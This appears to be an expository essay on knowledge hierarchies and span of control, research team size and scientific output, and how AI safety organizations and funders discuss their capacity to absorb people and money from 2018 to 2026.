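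Bloom and colleagues show that easier communication can widen or narrow an expert's span of control, because each question takes less time but workers ask more of them. Economists usually associate it with wider spans, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write that it lets the best experts hire many workers who know little. If the expert's cost stays the same, the effect depends on how problems are distributed. The span widens when a job has a long tail of rare problems, so that each further thing a worker learns removes a smaller share of the remaining questions. It narrows if each further thing removes a larger share.

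In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006), people also differ in skill, and the most skilled lead the largest teams. Easier communication then makes top experts worth more to every employer. An organization might therefore find it harder to hire or keep them, even though each could serve more people.

### Law firms

Law offices are a good place to test the theory because they sell little besides their lawyers' time and knowledge. Partners own the firm and usually take the hardest parts of a case, while associates are salaried lawyers who do the rest. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) used the 1992 Census of Services to study 9,283 American law offices. The average partner had only 0.6 associates, far fewer than the 25 workers in the example, probably because partners also work on cases and legal problems take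 a lot of explaining.

They assumed that a partner with n associates has (n + 1)ᵃ lawyers' worth of productive time, where a is less than 1 because lawyers lose time explaining things to each other. To estimate a, they also assumed that partners keep hiring until the next associate costs as much as he or she brings in. If that cost is close to the office's average revenue per lawyer, a must be close to 1.

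The estimate of a was 0.71. At that value, the first associate adds 64 percent of a lawyer's productive time, the second 55 percent and the fifth 43 percent. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the cost of associates limits hiring. The estimate varies widely by field of law. In offices that represent only negligence plaintiffs, a is about 0.50 and the first associate adds 41 percent of a lawyer's productive time. In corporate law, a is about 0.87 and the first associate adds 83 percent.

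Garicano and Hubbard then estimated what would happen if partners and associates each took a representative share of the office's problems instead of dividing them by difficulty. Revenue per lawyer would fall from $227,000 to $175,000 or less, so they conclude that hierarchy raises productivity by at least 30 percent.

Nobody has observed these offices working without a hierarchy, so the 30 percent estimate depends on the formula and on the assumption that partners hired the most profitable number of associates. The model also assumes that associates never accept lower pay to work under a partner who will train them well, though this surely happens. But the estimate changes little with one of the more doubtful inputs, the extra pay needed to attract associates who can work with less help. Multiplying that extra pay by ten raises the estimate only from 30 to 40 percent.

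An earlier paper, *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2005), tests the theory more simply by comparing American counties. In a larger market, lawyers can specialize in one field and learn it more deeply, so they should gain more by leaving routine work to associates. Garicano and Hubbard found that doubling local employment raised the share of lawyers working in offices with associates by 4.3 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from having more associates, while the share of lawyers who were partners over them hardly changed. The pattern also held among small, isolated counties, so it probably doesn't arise only because big-city lawyers get harder cases from elsewhere.

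The increase was 5.6 points among offices that mainly served businesses, but offices that mainly served individuals showed no clear increase. Lawyers in the offices serving individuals still specialized more in larger markets, so specialization alone was evidently not enough to create a hierarchy. Perhaps individuals' cases contain too few hard problems to keep an expert busy.

Garicano and Hubbard also point out that 11 percent of offices had exactly one associate. They argue that theories in which bosses exist to monitor or coordinate a team can't explain these offices, since one associate isn't a team. The argument goes too far, because a partner may well want to monitor a single associate.

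### Manufacturers in Europe and the United States

Bloom and colleagues compared the effects of easier communication and easier access to knowledge. They combined a 2006 survey of plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries with records of the software each firm used. The managers said how many people reported directly to them, how much they could invest without asking headquarters, and whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks. Workers mostly set the pace at only 11 percent of the plants.

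Two kinds of software served as proxies for easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems give plant managers up-to-date figures on sales, stocks and production, and computer-aided design and manufacturing tools help production workers solve problems on the factory floor. Internal data networks served as a proxy for easier communication.

As the theory predicts, plant managers with ERP systems made more decisions, and so did workers with design and manufacturing tools. Plants with these technologies also had wider spans of control. In firms with internal networks, both workers and plant managers made fewer decisions. The networks had no clear effect on spans, which fits a model that allows an effect in either direction.

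The contrast between the two kinds of software is the most convincing part of the study. Both kinds should have moved decisions downward if software mattered mainly because it made coordination easier, or upward if it mattered because headquarters could monitor people better.

Firms choose their software, though, and a company that already trusts its plant managers may be more likely to buy them an ERP system. Bloom and colleagues therefore used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier started, to predict which firms would have such a system. They also used differences in telecommunications costs between countries. The results became stronger, which supports a causal interpretation as long as distance from Walldorf has no other connection with how firms are run. That condition is hard to verify.

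Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, studied what happens when a firm adds a level of management. Their data cover more than 70,000 French manufacturers a year from 2002 to 2007. These firms produced about 90 percent of the sector's value added. The study sorted employees into four layers: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and directors.

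Firms with a single layer averaged about four employees. Based on hours worked, those with two layers averaged about 8, those with three about 42, and those with four about 110. These averages are not thresholds, but firms that added a layer had usually been growing beforehand, and most added just one. This pattern resembles the alternation of growth and reorganization that Greiner described, but without the crises.

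A new top layer is expensive because the firm has to pay somebody who can solve very rare problems. In return, everybody below can know less. If wages reflect knowledge, average pay in the existing layers should fall when a firm grows by adding a layer. A firm that grows without adding one can do so only if its people know more and need less help, so average pay should rise.

Caliendo and colleagues found both patterns, in every layer and in firms with any number of layers. Firms that added a layer lowered average pay by changing who worked in each layer, mostly by hiring less experienced people, and did not cut anyone's pay. Firms that grew without adding a layer hired people with more formal education, especially at the bottom.

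Average wages in the old layers could also have fallen because firms that added a layer promoted their best-paid workers into it. Caliendo and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the fall, since wages fell at every percentile of the old layers. Removing the best-paid workers would also lower every percentile somewhat, but it would have little effect near the bottom.

The firms weren't always shaped like the theory's pyramids, either. Among firms with four layers, only 57 percent had at least as many hours of work in each layer as in the one above it. The study describes how firms change as they grow, so it can't show that adding a layer caused them to grow faster or work better.

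### Adding AI to the hierarchy

AI could replace either the workers or the experts in Garicano's model, or help them do their jobs. To see the effects on span, the formula needs two more terms:

s = 1/(mh(1 − F) + v)

Here m is the number of problems each worker handles relative to before, and v is the share of an expert's time spent checking one worker's AI output. The values below are invented, and h is 0.2 throughout.

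| What AI does | m | F | v | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 80% | 0 | 25 |
| Helps workers solve more problems alone | 1 | 90% | 0 | 50 |
| Triples the problems each worker handles | 3 | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| Triples them, and workers pass up fewer | 3 | 95% | 0 | 33 |
| Does the same, but an expert must check some output | 3 | 95% | 4% | 14 |

Spans widen if AI mainly means fewer questions, and narrow if it mainly increases the work each person handles or creates output that only an expert can check. A narrower span doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of work an expert supports. In the third row, eight workers with AI handle as many problems as 25 did without it.

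*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds AI errors to Garicano's model. The AI can handle a certain range of problems but sometimes gives wrong answers that look right. Only people who know the subject can check and correct these answers, and doing so takes them time.

Xu and colleagues consider four arrangements, in which AI either does the work itself or helps a person do it, at the level of either the workers or the experts. If AI does the workers' tasks, the firm should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can check its output without asking an expert. In the other three arrangements, the firm can hire people who know less.

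In all four arrangements, spans first narrow and then widen as AI improves. When AI does the workers' tasks, for example, a firm might need only 15 workers instead of 25 while the same questions still reach its one expert, so the span falls to 15. Later, the workers are more knowledgeable and pass up fewer questions. If the number of questions falls by half, the firm needs only half an expert for its 15 workers, and the span rises to 30. In the other three arrangements, spans narrow at first because the firm hires people who know less and ask more.

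As support, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which early-career employment fell by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. Another study found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters. Both results fit a first phase in which firms need fewer workers but just as many experts. They also fit other explanations, such as firms putting off junior hiring until they know what AI can do, and neither study measured how many people each expert served.

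The model gives no dates, so a firm can't use it to work out which phase it is in. It also assumes, based on a 2024 study, that an AI's error rate doesn't depend on how capable it is. If more capable systems make fewer mistakes, or if a program can check the answers, experts will have less checking to do and the narrowing should be milder.

Xu and colleagues consider an earlier model by Ide and Talamàs the closest to their own. Its AI agents have a fixed level of knowledge and don't make this kind of mistake. The outcome depends on whether the agents can work on their own, as co-workers, or can only advise people.

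*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts wider spans, but only up to a limit. AI reduces the routine work of managing each person, but some decisions still need a human. An editor, for instance, has to decide whether to run a contested story even if AI drafts all the routine ones. If such decisions take 2 percent of a manager's time for each subordinate, no improvement in AI can raise the span above 50.

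The paper cites a 2025 study of more than 3,100 American public companies, in which Ewens and Giroud found that companies had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. This is more consistent with wider spans of control than with narrower ones. But companies that adopt AI may have been cutting management anyway, and the number of layers measures span only indirectly.

### What the model assumes

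Garicano's model works best where a firm knows in advance which problems are common and which are hard, so it can decide what to teach its workers. If the work changes, their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the share of problems they can solve falls from 80 percent to 40. Until they catch up, the expert's span drops from 25 workers to 8. This was part of GiveWell's difficulty in finding work for newcomers.

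The model also assumes that people can recognize a right answer. A worker either solves a problem or doesn't, and an expert can always solve it. If the expert can judge an answer only by redoing the work, h is close to 1, and an expert can supervise only 5 workers even if they solve 80 percent of their problems alone. *The Turing Valley* (2024), another model of AI in hierarchies, assumes that dealing with a referred problem takes as long as dealing with a new one. Having people or machines below them then changes which problems experts work on, but not how many they get through.

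Finally, workers have to know when to ask. Suppose that they are wrong about 10 percent of the problems they believe they have solved, and that an expert can check an answer in a quarter of the time it takes to deal with a question. Checking every answer would cut the span from 25 to about 12. Checking one in four would cut it only to 20, but would miss three-quarters of the mistakes, leaving undetected wrong answers to about 6 percent of all problems.

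## Research group size and scientific output

In a scientific laboratory, the expert who handles the hardest problems is usually the head, or principal investigator, who also chooses the questions, raises the money and trains the junior members. All of this takes time, so one might expect larger groups to produce less per person. Researchers can check this fairly easily against publication records, but finding out why it happens is much harder.

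### Biology laboratories

In *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker asked the heads of biology groups at UK universities how many people were in their groups, then counted the papers each head had published over the previous five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 people, including three PhD students and two postdocs (temporary researchers with doctorates), and published an average of 22 papers. Groups twice as large published only about 1.5 times as many papers.

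This looks like evidence that large groups are inefficient, but Cook and colleagues found a simpler explanation. A straight line fitted the data well:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9m

where m is the number of people in the group besides the head.

| People besides the head | Papers in five years | Papers per person | Added by the next member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
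| 9 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Papers per person fall steeply as a group grows because the single head's ten papers are averaged over more people. Each added member still contributes as many papers as the one before. Curves fitted the data no better than a straight line, so there was no sign of a size limit, though most of the groups had fewer than ten people.

A postdoc added about 3.5 papers over five years and a PhD student about 1.5. Since a group head added as many papers as five other members, Cook and colleagues concluded that a funder would get more papers by paying for new heads, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much. They warned that hiring more heads would probably lower the average quality of heads.

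The figure of 1.9 may not be the effect of adding a person, because good leaders attract both money and people. Suppose group members contributed nothing, and ordinary heads published 10 papers and attracted 5 people, while better heads published 20 and attracted 10. A straight line fitted to these groups would rise by two papers per member, almost exactly what the study found. Cook and colleagues also counted members at the end of the five years, so in some groups the papers may have come first and helped to pay for the people.

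Other studies disagree about whether size helps. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 of them. Twelve concerned research teams and were not designed to test whether the effect of size varied with the situation. Three of these found increasing returns to size, three found diminishing returns, three found constant returns, two found that a medium size was best, and one was unclear. For universities and institutes, nine of 13 studies found increasing returns, perhaps because an institution can share equipment and administration among many groups.

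### Critical mass

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, proposed a model of why larger institutions might do better. They counted pairs of colleagues, as Brooks did, but assumed that each pair adds to the group's work instead of taking time away from it. The strength of a group of N people is then

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

where a is what each person contributes alone and b is what each pair adds. Strength per person rises with size until people can't keep up with any more colleagues and the group splits into subgroups. Beyond this upper threshold, strength per person levels off or rises more slowly. Kenna and Berche's lower threshold, which they call critical mass, is always half the upper one.

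A made-up example shows where the half comes from. Suppose strength per person is 10 + 2N in groups of up to 12, and stays at 34 in larger ones. A new member adds 34 to a large group. The same person would add 28 to a group of four, raising it from 72 to 100, and 44 to a group of eight, raising it from 208 to 252. A new member starts to add more to the smaller group than to the large one when the smaller group has about six people, half of 12. Kenna and Berche describe groups below critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but this calculation shows only where a new person would add most, not whether a group would survive.

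The thresholds are estimates based on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded university research. A "group" in these data is everyone a university submitted in one subject, so it is closer to a department than to a laboratory.

| Subject | Critical mass | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or less | 4 or less |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Biology | 10.4 | 20.8 |
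| Physics | 12.7 | 25.4 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| Computer science | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11.3, 32.5 or 49.1 |

Three thresholds fitted the computer science data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche think this is because the subject combines several fields with different working habits, which may be right. Even so, a computer science department of 15 people cannot tell from these results whether it has reached critical mass.

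Good departments also find it easier to raise money and hire, so quality could cause growth. Kenna and Berche rejected this as the main explanation because quality would then keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score, and it doesn't. The argument is weak, since a department's quality could also level off once it has hired the best people available. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later article on the model, acknowledges that several citation analyses found no evidence of a critical mass.

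The model is consistent with the results for biology laboratories. A laboratory grows by adding junior people under one head, while a department can also add heads, who may help each other.

### Larger grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder should give a few researchers large grants or many researchers small ones. They compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology, using the formula

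I = aFᵇ

where I is a researcher's output or impact and F is the size of the grant. If b is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the output. For numbers of papers, b was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. At 0.4, doubling one researcher's grant produces 32 percent more papers, while giving the same money to a second, similar researcher produces 100 percent more.

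Small grants also did better at producing highly cited papers. The best paper from a researcher with twice the average grant had an expected citation count 58 percent higher than the best paper from a researcher with an average grant, but 14 percent lower than the best paper from a pair of researchers with average grants. The pair did better because results varied so much between researchers.

Fortin and Currie probably overstate how fast returns diminish. The exponent b was not clearly below 1 for papers in chemistry or for citations in any of the three fields. Fortin and Currie also lacked data on some other funding. If a researcher has $50,000 from elsewhere, doubling a $50,000 grant raises total funding by only half, and 32 percent more papers would then imply that b is about 0.7. The grants paid for expenses such as supplies and students, while universities presumably paid the researchers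 themselves, so a funder that also has to pay the researcher gains less by splitting a grant.

The most useful comparison is between the same researchers' output before and after their grants increased. On average, they did not publish more afterward, which suggests that money wasn't what limited them. However, any effect could be delayed, because a new student may take most of a four-year grant to publish anything.

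All these studies depend on weak measures of value. A group that spends a year discovering that a popular method doesn't work may publish one paper, while a group that applies the method to ten problems publishes ten. Citation counts are better than paper counts, but they partly reflect how famous the author is and how many people work on the topic.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tried to measure what kind of contribution a team makes, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. A "team" was everyone listed as an author on one paper, and its members may come from several laboratories.

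Their disruption index depends on whether later papers that cite a paper also cite the work it built on. It is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, nⱼ the number that cite both the paper and its references, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. Suppose there are ten later papers. If six cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, D is 0.4, and the paper has largely replaced what came before. If the numbers are one, six and three, D is −0.5, and the paper has mostly developed earlier work.

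Of single-author papers, 8.6 percent were among the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Ten-author papers were more likely to be among the most cited. The pattern held when the same person worked in teams of different sizes, so differences in who chooses small teams don't fully explain it. Engineering and computer science were exceptions, perhaps because the database omitted the conference papers where those fields publish much of their work.

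An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that among papers that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Cautious reviewers might have caused this, or small teams might have felt bound to the plans in their proposals.

Critics have since questioned the main result. Most papers have scores very close to zero, so a large difference in rank can reflect a trivial difference in score. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adjusted for changes in citation habits and found that disruption rose with team size, but only by 0.09 standard deviations between two authors and 25.

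Another problem is that larger teams list more references. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them alongside it, which lowers D. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Once the lists were equally long, disruption increased with team size.

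Huang and Xie also proposed an index that calculates D separately for each reference and takes the average. The index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and was much better than D at distinguishing prizewinning papers from ordinary ones.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the new index misclassifies development as disruption. Wu also co-wrote the 2019 study. Their example is a 1995 experiment that created a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms. It extended an experiment with rubidium from earlier that year. The sodium paper's D is −0.55, but its score on the new index is +0.61. This happens because a reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper itself, and most of a famous paper's references have far fewer.

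The objection is serious because it means the new index partly measures fame. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 50, and everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. The score for that reference is 0.9, yet a paper with ten citations, none of them shared with a reference that has 50, scores only 0.17. Large teams get more citations, which alone may explain their higher scores. Citation counts alone may also explain the index's success with prizewinning papers.

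The reply doesn't establish the original claim, however. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that those with several authors were more likely to be in the most developmental 5 percent. Large teams could also be overrepresented among the most disruptive papers, just as Nobel Prize-winning papers are overrepresented at both extremes. For now, whether larger teams appear more or less disruptive depends on the index used, so the relationship is a poor basis for choosing a team's size.

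### Flat and hierarchical teams

In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied how research teams divide their work. They used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what, and counted people as leaders if they did tasks such as conceiving the study, supervising or writing. The lead ratio is the share of a team's members who are leaders, so a team of ten with six leaders has a ratio of 0.6. A machine-learning model estimated this ratio for 16.4 million other papers. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ratios.

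Flatter teams combined more unusual ideas and had higher disruption scores. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting members published more in flat ones. These patterns remained after adjustment for team size and when the same person moved between teams. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large team could therefore become more innovative by sharing the leading roles, without getting smaller.

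Causation could also run the other way. A project with a new idea may need several people to think it through, while a routine one mostly needs people to collect data. The disruption result also relies on the disputed index. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) measured hierarchy by differences in career age instead, and found that larger computer science teams were less hierarchical. Xu and colleagues found that larger teams were generally more hierarchical, which suggests that the two studies measure different things.

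### Trainees per mentor

If the leader's time limits the size of a research group, trainees in large groups should fare worse. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, followed the careers of scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured group size by how many people the same mentor trained within five years of a trainee's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter. They counted a trainee as having "survived" in academia if he or she trained at least one person in the next 25 years.

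Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* reports that in physics in 1990, 61 percent of trainees from small groups stayed in academia, compared with only 33 percent from large ones. At those rates, about three of a mentor's five trainees would stay, as would about five of another mentor's 15, so the ten extra trainees would add only two academics.

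Trainees from large groups who stayed in academia went on to have more citations and more trainees of their own, but this doesn't show that large groups train people better. If equally promising people joined both kinds of group and the weakest left first, the third who stayed from large groups would outperform the 61 percent who stayed from small ones.

The survival gap may be partly an artifact of the data on mentors, which came from a website that relies on volunteers. They may be more likely to list a trainee who left science if the laboratory was famous. But the published version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025), found the same pattern at institutions of different prestige. Leaving academia also isn't necessarily a failure, since large groups may have better contacts in industry.

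A study of mathematicians also suggests that a mentor's time matters. It covered 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and found that successful mathematicians were much better mentors in the first third of their careers than in the last, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Study finds that young hotshots make better mentors*. Dean Malmgren, the study's first author, explained in Datascope Analytics' *Mentorship study published* (2010) that successful people have to oversee more and more others, so "face time with your protégés goes down". Age and changing interests could also explain the decline.

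Sharing supervision may help. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that PhD students benefited from having several supervisors instead of one.

### When a leading scientist dies

An unexpected death is better evidence of what a leader contributes, because it removes the leader for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going. In 2010, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that after 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly or young, their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

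In 2019, Azoulay and colleagues studied fields in which a dominant scientist had died. The scientist's collaborators then published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A dominant scientist can therefore help collaborators while discouraging outsiders, and studies that count only a group's own papers miss the effect on outsiders.

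### Drug companies and AI

In the 1990s, the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal records from large drug companies to study research productivity. Research programs were more productive in companies with larger and more varied research efforts, partly because discoveries in one program helped others. This resembles the finding that universities gain more from size than single teams do. It also fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that an organization's existing knowledge helps it use new knowledge.

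AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues found that natural science papers using AI methods came from teams about a fifth smaller than those behind papers that didn't. The difference was greatest among junior researchers. Most of the papers predate today's AI agents, and projects that suit AI may have needed fewer people anyway. But if AI does replace junior researchers, a group could produce more papers for a while but train fewer future group leaders.

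## How AI safety organizations and funders came to speak of absorbing people and money, 2018 to 2026

Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. In 2018, organizations in this movement seemed to contradict themselves about hiring. In surveys by 80,000 Hours, the median leader said they would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet the organizations together had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year and had turned away applicants who looked well qualified.

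### Hiring slots

80,000 Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, suggested that organizations might value a better hire highly yet turn away capable applicants because they limited their own growth. The organizations in the survey had fewer than 30 people each. If a group of 25 had decided to grow by no more than 20 percent a year, it would have five "hiring slots". A slightly better person in one of those slots would be worth a lot, but the group would reject the sixth-best applicant, however capable.

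80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* reports that the survey also asked leaders how much money they would need today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire doing no work, for them or anyone else, for three years. That question values someone who has already joined. An organization deciding whether to hire still has to find the person, and some hires don't work out. Suppose a good hire is worth $500,000, half of all hires turn out to be good and the rest are worth nothing, and each attempt uses $200,000 worth of senior staff's time. The next hire is then worth $50,000 on average, a tenth of what the survey answer suggests.

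This resolves most of the contradiction, but the cap itself has less support. The post argued that newcomers need training, a manager and time to earn trust with important work, and it cited GiveWell's account of its own hiring. These are reasons to expect a rate limit like Penrose's, but the post didn't estimate how fast a group could grow. It relied partly on the usual advice to hire slowly, which 80,000 Hours had heard at Y Combinator, a program for start-ups. It also greatly exaggerated when it warned of "factorial growth" in possible sources of conflict between people. Factorial growth would mean an increase of about 670 billion times as a group goes from 10 people to 20, but the number of pairs only grows about fourfold.

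The post suggested that more readers work for government agencies and other large employers, which could "absorb many more people simultaneously". Here "absorb" referred to people, as it does in most of the later documents on hiring. Several commenters disliked the phrase "talent constrained" because it implied that there were too few applicants, when the shortage was in the capacity to employ them. 80,000 Hours replied that it was already writing about whether to drop such phrases.

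### Hierarchies and "stacking"

Around the same time, the grantmaker Nick Beckstead said in an interview that effective altruism had no scalable use for large numbers of people. Teach for America could train thousands of graduates for one well-defined job, but nobody needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy.

In 2019, Jan Kulveit proposed more hierarchy as an answer to this problem, meaning that work should be divided into parts with somebody found for each, rather than directed by orders from the top. Ten thousand people are hard to coordinate as one crowd, and 200 local groups are still difficult, but 5 to 25 regional coordinators could manage. (That gives each coordinator between 8 and 40 groups.) Similarly, a research institute could keep the most important questions and pass its second- and third-best ones to people outside. Kulveit guessed that a layered system for career advice could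 serve about a hundred times as many people as one organization that selected only the most promising.

The proposal treats the limit as a problem of organization, which an able group can change, rather than a fact about people. Kulveit admitted that some work may not divide well and that few people know how to build such structures, but was optimistic that the movement had enough people who do. No trial supported this, and the guess of a hundredfold gain came with no calculation.

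Some years later Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment research doesn't divide among researchers. Soares said that researchers "stack" if four times as many of them finish the job in about a quarter of the time, and that alignment researchers did not seem to. Each newcomer with the vision to lead research set off in a new direction, so adding one did not speed up the others. Assistants and operations staff might make a leader about twice as fast. If every direction took 30 years to reach a solution, more leaders would not shorten the wait.

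That last case is extreme, as Soares knew. Suppose instead that each direction takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. One leader needs 30 years on average. With four leaders on separate paths, the first to finish needs an average of 24 years, and with nine, 22. Four whose work stacked perfectly would need seven and a half. But separate paths also improve the chance of success. If only one direction in ten leads to a solution, one leader has a 10 percent chance of finding it, while four have a 34 percent chance that at least one of them will. One commenter objected that researchers do stack in this sense, because they can explore many directions in parallel.

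The claim that one research direction can use only a few people is about size, unlike the point about hiring slots. The evidence is Soares's impression of a handful of prominent researchers and his several failed attempts to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction. Another commenter replied that a good researcher shouldn't expect to be good at managing projects as well. If so, the attempts may have failed because of how Soares ran them, not because of the nature of the work.

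### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a report he wrote for MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. The interviewees said that each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality suffered, so even organizations with money lacked "the capacity to absorb and develop" the newcomers.

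Organizations responded by becoming extremely selective. They wanted people who could choose their own research questions and work without much help. They put little trust in credentials and interviews, and relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague who had. This protects senior people's time, but it means few juniors get the experience they need to supervise others later. But at some larger organizations, managers had time for more people and could not get the positions through the bureaucracy.

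AI tools seemed to make the shortage worse. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

The report updated one from May 2024, which sorted researchers into three types. Connectors create new research agendas, iterators run experiments on existing ones, and amplifiers manage and support the others. Organizations then mostly wanted iterators, because one connector had typically founded each organization and everyone else worked on the founder's agenda. This partly supports Soares, since new leaders did found their own organizations, but it also suggests that quite a few researchers can stack under one leader. By late 2025, most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable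 within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not specifically checked.

MATS has an interest in the answers because it trains newcomers, and its report recommends more of what training programs do. MATS ends the report by inviting donations and thanks three funders for their support, and funders were also among the interviewees. MATS chose the interviewees, who included relatively few people in governance and no rejected applicants, and described the result as a synthesis of impressions.

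Interviews like these are good evidence of how employers choose and what they believe is holding them back, but poor evidence of what actually limits their growth. An employer who says there is nobody to supervise a junior might mean that juniors aren't worth the trouble, however large the organization is. To tell which is true, somebody would have to record how many juniors each senior person supervised and what happened to the work when that number rose.

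*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the posts and documents its author could find in late April, reached similar conclusions about senior researchers. The author acknowledges relying heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving staff, so the review isn't independent confirmation. The author had been around AI safety for only four months but showed the draft to more experienced people.

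The review is most useful for identifying gaps in the evidence. Many research fellowships accept under 3 percent of applicants, yet many also leave places empty. The author found almost no public information on what policy organizations need, and no solid evidence that the field is short of founders. The case for a shortage looked clearer in operations. Hiring a good head of operations might let an organization take on several more researchers, but the candidates tended to be either committed and junior or experienced and uncommitted.

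An April 2026 post made the same complaint about generalists, meaning people who run programs, recruit and manage. Research fellowships were training over 2,000 people that year, while about seven programs for other roles were training around 300. The writers reported that research jobs drew dozens of qualified applicants, but that other jobs often drew hundreds of applicants of whom five or fewer were qualified. They had spoken to about 30 senior leaders. They were announcing a new program to train generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

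Being "qualified" here usually included knowing the field and sharing its aims, which rules out nearly everyone outside it. A commenter on the April review was astounded that anyone could see no outside candidates for building up a field, when the environmental movement has been doing such work for over a century. Part of the shortage could therefore come from the requirements. An organization that dropped them would have more candidates but would need more time to explain the field to each one, and nobody has compared the gain with the added time.

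Nick (2026) took the applicants' side in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking why excellent candidates could not find jobs working on problems that were supposedly urgent and neglected. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that a need for more people didn't mean organizations had "the management capacity to absorb more people". Nick answered that funders should then pay for middle managers and training, and pointed to the technology companies that hired aggressively during the pandemic. Many of those companies later laid people off, so the example also counts against rapid hiring. His argument about managers is stronger, because if organizations lack supervision, the next grant should go to increasing it.

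### The money expected from 2026

Meanwhile, funding was growing fast. An unofficial digest from the summer of 2026 estimated how much the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give in 2026. The five that planned to give the most in 2026 are listed below.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | $60 million | $350 million |
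| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Total | $525 million | $1.73 billion |

If these plans are carried out, funding will have more than tripled in a year. But several of the figures are guesses. The first figure leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving didn't publish, and Longview's expected total comes from doubling its total for the first six months.

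Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Its plans for that year included about $1 billion for AI and $1 billion for charities that GiveWell recommends. That would leave nothing for its other causes, so some of the money will probably go out later than planned.

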